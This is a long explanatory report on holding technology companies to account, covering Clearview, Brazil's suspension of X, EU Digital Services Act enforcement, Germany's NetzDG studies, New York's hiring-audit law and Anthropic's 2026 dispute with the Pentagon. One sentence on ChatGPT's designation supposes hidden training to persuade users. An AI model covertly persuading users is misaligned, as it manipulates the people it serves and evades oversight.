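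Regulators investigated Clearview, ruled against it and announced heavy fines, but accountability still failed because they could not enforce the penalties. A regulator cannot enforce its decisions against a company whose bank account, staff and customers are all beyond its reach. The Dutch authority has looked into making Clearview's directors personally liable, which would give them a reason to avoid travelling to Europe. The fines may also have discouraged European police forces from becoming customers. Sweden's regulator had fined the Swedish police for using Clearview in 2021.

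American plaintiffs got further with an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting face scans and lets individuals sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed never to sell its face database to most private companies in the United States. Illinois police lost access for five years. Other police forces and federal agencies, including ICE, could keep using the database, so the settlement restricted private buyers much more than government.

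Clearview could not afford a large payment in a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement giving the plaintiffs a 23 per cent stake in the company's value. The plaintiffs therefore stand to gain if the business they objected to grows.

### Brazil's suspension of X

Brazil's Supreme Court could put more pressure on X than European regulators could on Clearview, because X had more than 20 million users in Brazil. The dispute grew out of the events of 8 January 2023, when supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed Brazil's Congress, presidential palace and Supreme Court. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who oversaw the investigations, ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and threatening democratic institutions. X refused some of the orders and accumulated fines. On 17 August 2024, it closed its Brazilian office, claiming that Moraes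 had threatened its legal representative with arrest.

Brazilian law requires foreign companies that operate in the country to have a representative there. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one, and when it did not, he suspended the whole service on 30 August. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000, for anyone who used a virtual private network to get round the ban. To collect X's fines, he froze the bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controlled. X then blocked the user accounts as ordered, named a representative and paid 28.6 million reais, and Moraes restored the service on 8 October.

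X and Musk called the orders censorship and said Moraes was secretly demanding the removal of his political opponents, including a sitting senator, without due process. Moraes replied that Musk had confused freedom of expression with a freedom to attack others, and that a company that disagrees with a court order can appeal but cannot ignore it. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension, though one of them, Luiz Fux, had reservations about penalising people who were not part of the case.

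The court had good grounds to require X to appoint a representative and pay its fines. Without these, no Brazilian judge could have enforced anything against X, including a ruling in favour of an ordinary user. The danger was also real, since in 2025 the court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election.

The free-speech objection is stronger against the original blocking orders and the fines for users. Many of the orders were secret, so the public could not tell which accounts had incited violence and which had merely insulted the court. Moraes also supervised the investigations, issued the orders and judged compliance, and the people under investigation had targeted him. India, too, punished Twitter for lacking a compliance officer while demanding that it remove journalists' accounts. Governments can use the same legal tool to enforce the law or to make a platform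 serve them, and publishing the orders would help outsiders tell which they are doing.

In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court went further and held that platforms can sometimes be liable for users' posts even if no court has ordered the posts removed. The ruling moved Brazil away from the kind of immunity that Section 230 provides, just after its courts had shown that they could enforce the new rule.

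### Cases that never reach a judgment

Famous verdicts are a poor guide to how often companies face consequences for harm. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains that the two sides usually settle when they expect the same result and go to trial when they disagree. Suppose 100 people sue a platform. The company is plainly at fault in 70 cases, plainly not at fault in 10, and the other 20 could go either way. The clear cases are settled or dropped, the other 20 go to trial, and plaintiffs win half. The trial results would be the same if the company had been plainly at fault in only 10 cases and plainly not at fault in 70.

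Companies also have a reason to settle the cases they most fear losing in public. A rural Kentucky school district's suit over what social media had cost schools was due to be the first of its kind to go to trial, in 2026, as a test for more than 1,200 similar suits. The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* reports that those three companies settled on undisclosed terms. Meta did the same less than four weeks before the trial date, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). In July 2025, a trial over shareholders' claims that Facebook's directors had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg reached its second day before the directors settled. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify but had not yet done so.

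Plaintiffs also drop strong cases. Apple sued NSO in a case very similar to WhatsApp's, but dropped the suit in September 2024 because continuing might have exposed "vital security information". A researcher counting outcomes would record this as a case NSO did not lose.

The largest group missing from court cases is people who never sue because they don't know that anything happened. A parent can see that a child spends six hours a day on Instagram, but the targets of Pegasus in 2019 learned of it because WhatsApp told them, and Facebook users learned about Cambridge Analytica from a newspaper. Secret surveillance and covert influence are therefore likely to be underrepresented in court, and the cases that do appear will tend to involve a rich plaintiff, a leak or a mistake by those carrying out the surveillance.

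## How the European Union has enforced the Digital Services Act

A voter who suspects that a platform is distorting an election would struggle to prove an injury in court, but the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the Act's strictest rules against the largest services. It can demand internal documents, order changes and impose fines. National regulators supervise smaller services.

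### From designation to audit

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the European Commission designates a service, its owner has four months to comply. Several companies have fought designation in court. The retailers Zalando and Amazon lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed, according to *Digital Services Act*, an overview of the law (Peers, 2026).

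Every year, the owner of a designated service must assess the systemic risks the service creates, including the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections and public debate. The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. It must also keep a searchable public archive of the advertisements it shows and give researchers access to data.

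X was designated in April 2023, and its first risk assessment was due on 28 August. X submitted it on 14 September, after the Commission had written to ask about risks to elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). When X later cited its audit report in its defence, the Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit at face value, particularly one that reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Such an audit offers little protection against breaches of those duties.

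A platform can also assess a risk without doing enough to reduce it. In December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. If this is right, Meta identified the problem every year, as the law requires, but did too little about it.

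The right to data may matter more in the long run. Researchers can request data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data. The academics who ran the 2020 Facebook experiments needed Meta's permission, but under the Act a company that refuses a valid request risks a fine.

### The case against X

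If the Commission suspects a breach, it usually begins by requesting information. It sent X the first of six requests in October 2023 and opened formal proceedings on 18 December. Its staff also interviewed researchers and tested X's website. On 12 July 2024 the Commission issued preliminary findings, which set out the alleged breaches so that the company can respond. X's outside advisers spent five days examining the case file in a secure room, and X replied in September after two extensions. On 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, the Commission announced a €120 million fine against X, its first under the Act.

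According to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, €45 million of the fine was for X's blue checkmarks. Twitter had given these to accounts after confirming who owned them. X began selling them to subscribers but kept the design and the word "verified". *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. X also placed subscribers' replies higher up, so anyone running an influence operation could buy credibility and reach.

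Another €35 million was for X's advertising archive. Users had to choose one country and one advertiser, and could not search by an advertisement's content or by who had paid for it, so the archive was of little use to anyone who did not already know which advertiser to look up. X's software also checked for updates 100 times, at two seconds each, before delivering a report, so even an empty report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A French study found in the archive only 58 per cent of the advertisements that a sample of users had seen. A working archive would have let rivals and reporters find the German FDP's contradictory climate advertisements.

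The remaining €40 million was for obstructing researchers. X approved no applications for data before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8 per cent of them by that May. It rejected some applicants solely because they worked outside the EU, even though they were studying risks inside it. Its terms of service also banned scraping (collecting public posts automatically). These figures make X's statement that it shares data on influence operations with approved researchers less reassuring.

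X argued that the rules were vague and untested, that the Commission had given it no guidance, and that it had acted in good faith. The Commission replied that a company must follow a new law from the day it applies, though a fine can be smaller because the law is new. X's complaint about vagueness was fair for the rule on which research projects qualify for data, since "systemic risk" is hard to define. Vagueness is a much less plausible explanation for a wait of more than three minutes for an empty report.

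The decision gave X 90 working days to stop misleading users about the checkmarks and to submit a plan for fixing the other two problems. The Commission approved the plan in July 2026. X promised to make searches of its advertisements better and faster, give eligible researchers free data and end the ban on their scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). An outside auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations.

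The European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, judged X's plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it a month later, but only after clarifying several points that X must consider. *X's plan for remedying EU digital law breaches* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the approval spared X further penalty payments while it makes the changes. X has until January 2027, so researchers may have to wait more than three years from the opening of the case for the access that the law already required.

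### Fines, daily penalties and settlements

The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. In the deterrence model, a fine of this size would outweigh any gain up to $1.2 billion even if Meta had only a one-in-ten chance of paying it. The Commission has imposed three fines, totalling €870 million.

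The Commission can also impose a daily penalty on a company that does not comply with a decision. Article 76 of the Act limits the penalty to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover, which for Meta would be about $27.5 million a day. The article is awkwardly worded, and some summaries, including Peers's, give the limit as 5 per cent of annual turnover per day, which for Meta would be about $10 billion a day.

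Blocking a service is much harder. Peers explains that the service must essentially have refused to remove illegal content, and that a court must be involved. In Brazil, by contrast, a single judge suspended X.

A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments, which the Commission makes legally binding. This can be much quicker than imposing a fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and permanently withdrew them in August, 105 days after the case began.

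Meta's commitments took longer. On 30 November 2026 the company settled complaints that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and to appeal against removals. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. People who object to the removal or demotion of their posts will be able to explain why and attach evidence. Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

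### Political cases and the rest

Most of the European Commission's cases have little to do with authoritarian rule. The relevant ones concern elections, public debate, or outsiders' ability to examine a platform. The dates below come mainly from the Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, which covers events up to 6 November 2026, and from its later announcements.

| Elections, public debate and outside scrutiny | Opened | Status in early December 2026 |
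|---|---|---|
| X: illegal content, manipulation of information, recommendations | December 2023, widened January 2026 | No final decision |
| Meta: disinformation and the visibility of political content | April 2024 | No final decision |
| TikTok: risks to elections, after Romania's annulled vote | December 2024 | No final decision |
| X: checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
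| TikTok: advertising archive | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| TikTok and Meta: researchers' access | February and April 2024 | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| Meta: reporting illegal content and appealing against removals | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 |

| Children, scams, design and illegal goods | Opened | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
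| TikTok: addictive design and harmful recommendations | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, February and November 2026 |
| Meta: addictive design | May 2024 | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Temu: illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 |

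Preliminary findings are accusations, and companies often dispute them. TikTok disputed the November finding that its feed can lead children and vulnerable users to harmful content, calling it "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The July case against Meta concerns features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports. Critics said Meta's American settlement left some features unchanged, including infinite scrolling.

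None of the three investigations that deal directly with elections and political content has ended. In the Romanian case, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its records on 5 December 2024, the day after Romania's president released intelligence about the campaign on the platform. It opened formal proceedings less than two weeks later. The order may have saved evidence that TikTok could otherwise have deleted, but the investigation was still open when Romania voted again in May 2025, so voters had to choose a president without knowing what the evidence showed.

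Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of the subject. As Fabbri notes, the Commission described X's breaches as "self-explanatory", and anyone could have timed the advertising searches. It takes much more work to show that a ranking algorithm endangers an election, and experiments on X and Facebook have produced conflicting results on how far ranking affects political attitudes. But a company breaks the law if it fails to assess a foreseeable risk properly or to take reasonable steps against it, whether or not its platform changed votes, and such a failure should be easier to prove. The Commission may also be cautious because the political cases are the most likely to provoke the United States. Its correspondence with the companies is mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributes to the delay.

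On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which reports 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine, so the same rules will soon apply to it. By about the end of the year, OpenAI will have to start assessing, among other things, how the service affects elections. If this duty extends to ordinary conversations, it could expose hidden training to persuade users, which the chatbot experiments suggest would work. The Commission had not published its decision by early November, so it was unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covered besides search.

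### The charge of censorship

American officials call the Act a form of online censorship. After the fine on X, senior officials including Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused Europe of targeting American companies, according to Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act*. Later that month the State Department barred five people from entering the United States. They were Thierry Breton, who had championed the Act as a commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the ban.

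X and Elon Musk have asked the General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US government applied to support them. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens and was enforcing them "objectively, transparently and with a solid case".

The fine on X does not fit the charge of censorship well. The Commission did not penalise X for leaving up any post or for any user's political views. Most of the changes it ordered would give the public more information. The one that comes closest to controlling speech would require X to stop misleadingly amplifying accounts with checkmarks, regardless of the opinions those accounts express. The EU also did not write the law with Musk in mind. Peers (2025), in *The Digital Service's Act Main Character*, points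 out that it was drafted before he bought Twitter, though the final text was published on the day he completed the purchase.

The claim that Europe singles out American companies is even weaker. Chinese-owned AliExpress and Temu account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines, or 86 per cent. American companies do face many of the open investigations, but they also own many of the largest services.

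In court, the American government makes a different argument. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission reached American companies outside its jurisdiction and held a shareholder liable for a company's conduct. The jurisdictional objection is unconvincing for X itself, which has an Irish subsidiary and about 115 million monthly users in the EU. The objection to including Musk and his other businesses is more serious, because it affects the maximum fine. If a platform has a turnover of €2.5 billion and its owner's other companies have another €17.5 billion, the maximum is €150 million when only the platform counts and €1.2 billion when they all do. The Commission borrowed its approach from competition law, where a parent company is often liable for the conduct of a subsidiary it controls. Without such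 a rule, an owner could keep the maximum low by holding the platform in a small company.

Better evidence for the censorship charge comes from outside the formal decisions. In August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Breton published a letter warning Musk about his duties under the Act and the spread of harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with its president, and Breton left office the next month. No penalty followed, but a commissioner had publicly linked a law that carries heavy fines to an interview with a presidential candidate.

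The formal decisions also can't show what companies remove because they fear a fine. A cautious company might remove or demote lawful posts about immigration, for example, to avoid a dispute over its effect on public debate. Some of the rules discourage this. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief, who presented Meta's commitments as protecting free expression. The commitment to make appeals easier supports that description, but easier reporting may also lead Meta to remove more posts.

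The Commission's own accountability is incomplete. It investigates, brings the charges and decides on the penalty, and politicians run it. The General Court can annul its decisions, but the challenge to the X fine is the first that court has received against a penalty under the Act. A Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released the X decision in January 2026, before the Commission had published it, which is hard to reconcile with Regnier's claim that enforcement is transparent. Fabbri argues that much of this secrecy is unnecessary, since outside researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the findings without confidential information.

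American pressure could weaken enforcement even if the censorship charge is mostly wrong. A commissioner who signs the next large fine now has to consider a possible travel ban, as well as the EU's trade talks with Washington. Regnier said the dispute would not affect relations with the United States. The Commission may have accepted X's plan over the Board's objections as a concession, but it may equally have judged a flawed plan better than months of further argument. The audit due after January 2027 should show whether the Board was right to doubt the plan.

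## Studies of whether accountability rules change company conduct

The European Commission's cases show that a regulator can fine a platform and obtain a promise from it. To learn whether such rules change what companies do, and whether anyone benefits, researchers need a comparison with people, places or companies that the rule did not affect. They have made a few good comparisons, mostly about hate speech. Almost none of this work measures surveillance or democratic backsliding, partly because outsiders can count hateful posts but not secret searches of a police database.

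### Germany's hate-speech law

More than a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose sharply. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, persuaded Facebook, Google and Twitter to promise to remove hate speech promptly. Some months later he concluded that they were not taking users' complaints seriously and drafted the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which became law in October 2017. From January 2018, platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove illegal posts after a complaint, within 24 hours in the clearest cases, and publish regular reports on the complaints they received. Platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal posts risked fines of up to €50 million.

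Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, used the law as a natural experiment. Their study of Twitter worked as follows:

1. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee".
2. Google software gave each tweet a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of readers who would find it offensive. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41 and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.80.
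3. They divided users into those who followed the far-right party AfD and those who did not. AfD followers posted more toxic tweets about refugees, so the law should have affected them more.
4. They calculated a difference-in-differences estimate: the change in followers' average score after the law, minus the change in other users' average.
5. They checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before the law.

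The estimated drop was 0.018, or about 5 per cent of the average score. When the team compared the most toxic quarter of users with everyone else, the drop was 19 per cent. The larger figure is less trustworthy because the team chose these users based on tweets they posted before the law. Someone who was in the top quarter because of a few angry months would probably have calmed down anyway, and that drop would have appeared just as the law took effect.

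Twitter also tightened its worldwide rules on hateful conduct in December 2017, which could have lowered AfD followers' scores without any German law. A comparison with Austria deals with this problem better, because Austrians use the same platform in the same language but NetzDG did not apply there. Jiménez Durán and colleagues report that Andres and Slivko (2021) made this comparison and found that the monthly volume of hateful tweets about migration and religion fell by around 2.5 per cent in Germany relative to Austria. The two studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both suggest a modest effect. The Austrian comparison may understate the effect if Austrians posted fewer angry replies once German tweets had disappeared.

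### From tweets to attacks

Jiménez Durán and colleagues then studied 10,080 attacks and other incidents directed at refugees. They worked out where 34,389 users of the AfD's Facebook page lived and compared 4,466 municipalities before and after the law. Incidents fell by a further 1 per cent for each additional standard deviation of AfD Facebook users per head. This percentage is approximate because most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter, so the team had to transform the counts.

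The end of the refugee crisis, rather than the law, might explain the decline in incidents in places with many AfD Facebook users, but the inflow of refugees had already slowed greatly by the spring of 2016, more than a year before the law. The decline also does not look like a general calming of right-wing areas, because incidents rose in places with many AfD voters relative to other places.

The law apparently worked by making attacks harder to organise. Its estimated effect was twice as large for attacks with several perpetrators as for attacks by one person, although the team could establish the number of perpetrators in only 9 per cent of cases. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes towards refugees. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar split in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor,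 a social network for neighbours. Twitter's archive contains only tweets that were not deleted, so deletions account for some of the measured fall in toxicity.

For a national estimate, the team compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of other countries that had matched Germany's hate-crime figures before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic version. This estimate is less reliable than the municipal one, because few of the countries available for the mix had experienced anything like Germany's refugee crisis, and some of the later fall in hate crimes might have happened without the law.

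However, civil-society groups working against online hate, interviewed for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, thought NetzDG had done little to reduce the amount of hate speech or the number of people who saw it. The law made platforms delete posts faster, but it depended on someone complaining and did not change the algorithms that recommend posts. The two findings are compatible because a moderator who reads hundreds of hateful posts a week would hardly notice 2.5 per cent fewer, yet a small change across a whole country can still prevent some attacks.

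*Germany's NetzDG*, an early study of the law, found that platforms did not "take down, ask later", though opponents had predicted they would delete anything doubtful to avoid a fine. Twitter received nearly 500,000 reports in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets, so it evidently rejected many complaints. The share removed does not show whether Twitter removed the right tweets. According to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, the German government could not judge the quality of platforms' decisions in its 2020 evaluation because it lacked the data.

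Moderation also appears not to drive people off platforms, despite fears that it would. Use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube rose by about 8 per cent in Germany, relative to their use in other countries and to the use of Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia. Even if moderation attracts users, platforms may not do more of it voluntarily because, as Jiménez Durán and colleagues point out, human reviewers are expensive, and revenue from the extra users may not cover the cost.

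The companies' reports were less successful. Facebook reported fewer than 2,000 complaints under NetzDG for the first half of 2018, while Twitter reported more than 260,000. Facebook had steered most users towards its ordinary reporting tool and did not count the complaints made there. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for the incomplete figures, as *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) notes.

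### Copies in less free countries

Germany's NetzDG modestly reduced hate there but may have done harm elsewhere. Justitia, a Danish think tank, argued in 2019 that the law had become a prototype for online censorship, and counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar rules, including Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and Vietnam. Russian legislators had introduced their bill within weeks of the German parliament's vote, and Reporters Without Borders called it a copy. Turkey followed in 2020 with a law that required large platforms to appoint a local representative and answer complaints within 48 hours. Courts could cut a platform's bandwidth by up to 90 per cent if it refused to appoint a representative. Turkish politicians cited Germany as their model.

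This is good evidence that governments used NetzDG to justify their own laws, but much weaker evidence that they would have censored less without it. Russia had been blocking websites without a court order since 2012, and a government determined to silence critics can write a law without a German model. The German example may have mattered more diplomatically, because a European minister who objects to Turkey's law has to explain how Germany's differs.

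Defenders of NetzDG can point out that it created no new speech offences and that platforms can contest fines in Germany's independent courts. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend basing moderation rules on existing law to avoid new restrictions on speech. That protects people only where existing law is tolerable. In Thailand, for example, a platform that removed illegal posts would be removing criticism of the monarchy.

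Alkiviadou (2025) argues in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* that both NetzDG and the Digital Services Act endanger free expression and equal treatment because they hand decisions about speech to private companies. This objection is largely untested because data on wrongful removals are missing. The claim about copying needs a different test, which would compare how takedown demands changed in countries that copied the laws and in similar countries that did not.

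### What platforms declare to the EU

To help fill the gap in the data, the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms since September 2023 to send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. Each record includes the reason for the decision and whether software made it. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days and compared them with the transparency reports that the same companies publish under the Act.

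| Platform | Automation in its own report | Automation in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| X | 36.5% of actions on content, 74.3% of actions on accounts | None |
| Facebook | 94% of removed posts | No fully automated decisions |
| Instagram | 98% of removed posts | No fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | 45% of removals | 95% |

Platforms may have made some of these contradictory reports in good faith. Meta has people check its software's accuracy and may have counted this as human involvement, though Trujillo and colleagues argue that it shouldn't count because nobody reviews the individual decisions. The database's design also contributed, because it had no category for actions against whole accounts and many platforms filed these under "other".

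X is harder to excuse. Its report listed about 2 million actions in 54 days, but it sent the database only 466,400 records in 100 days. The shortfall may be partly lawful, because most of the 2 million actions were against spam and manipulation, and the Act exempts bulk commercial spam. But X also declared, implausibly, that it had acted on every item the day it appeared, that it had used no automation, and that 99.8 per cent of its decisions concerned "synthetic media". The error about speed matters because removing illegal content too late does little good, as the title of *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) indicates.

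Later work found similar problems. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that many platforms do not explain how they compile their statistics, which makes companies difficult to compare. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) used the database to audit moderation during an election, a subject closer to a democratic outcome than those of the other studies of the database. But the platforms still wrote the explanations of which rule a post had broken, in whatever words they chose.

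All these audits compare one company declaration with another. A conflict between the two means that at least one is wrong or that they use different definitions, but both could be false even when they agree. To check what a platform actually does, an outsider would have to collect posts independently and track which ones disappear. The database also cannot show whether the Act changed moderation, because it contains no records from before the Act applied.

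### Risk assessments and their auditors

The Act's yearly risk assessments should reveal more, because an independent auditor checks them. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that after a negative audit, the platform must fix the problem, document the repair and undergo another evaluation. This process works only if the auditor finds the problem, which depends on how the auditor chooses what to examine.

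Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same platform if they sampled its removals differently. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 1 per cent of them political, and a fifth of the political removals are mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 removals would contain about ten political posts, and the chance of finding no mistakes among ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. An auditor who sampled 500 political removals would expect to find 100 mistakes.

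Much of the research on these assessments is still about how to do them. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), published three years after the first assessments were due, offers a decision tree for judging a platform's effect on fundamental rights. Such tools could make the reports comparable, but they do not show that an assessment has made any platform safer. The Commission's accusation over Meta's scam advertisements suggests that some assessments have not made platforms safer. However, regulators chose to pursue that case, so it may not be typical.

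### Hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

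For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law covers only software that replaces human discretion or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law. Two companies could use the same program and only one would have to publish an audit. The Department of Homeland Security has similar freedom to decide that its own AI tools are not "high-impact".

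Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination suit. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers mainly published good results.

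Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Of these audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Some had little to do with hiring because the auditors had tested the software on applicants with randomly generated scores.

Missing data made even the genuine results doubtful. If a tool selects s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and the ethnicity of another x applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

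s/(n + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

Suppose the tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.9, which looks acceptable. If another 50 applicants are of unknown ethnicity, the true ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown ethnicity were counted. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If they resemble the known applicants, the share is 28 per cent.

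*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. This may have spared applicants a biased program, but it could equally have left them with a biased recruiter, and no law requires audits of recruiters.

Enforcement relied on complaints from applicants, who rarely knew that software had rejected them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection testified that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never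 reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same documents.

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. If many more audits then appear, weak enforcement was a large part of the problem. If few do, the more likely cause is that employers are free to decide that the law does not apply to them.

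## AI developers and governments: the record so far

Employers in New York City could avoid the city's law on hiring software by deciding that it did not cover them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, faced even less regulation, because few legislatures had passed any law aimed at them before 2025. The companies' own contracts contained the main written limits on how customers could use their models. In 2026 the American military tried to make one developer remove such limits, and the dispute led to two conflicting court rulings.

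### Anthropic's contract and the Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms to let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

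Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. As Judge Rita Lin later noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that the company could not see what the military asked Claude and could not alter or shut down a model the military had installed.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

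Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

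The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of Defense up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he signed the formal determination, which relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

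### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on the same day. In California, it challenged the label issued under a 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. In Washington, it challenged the label issued under a 2018 law, because only the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, can review labels under that law.

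Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk.

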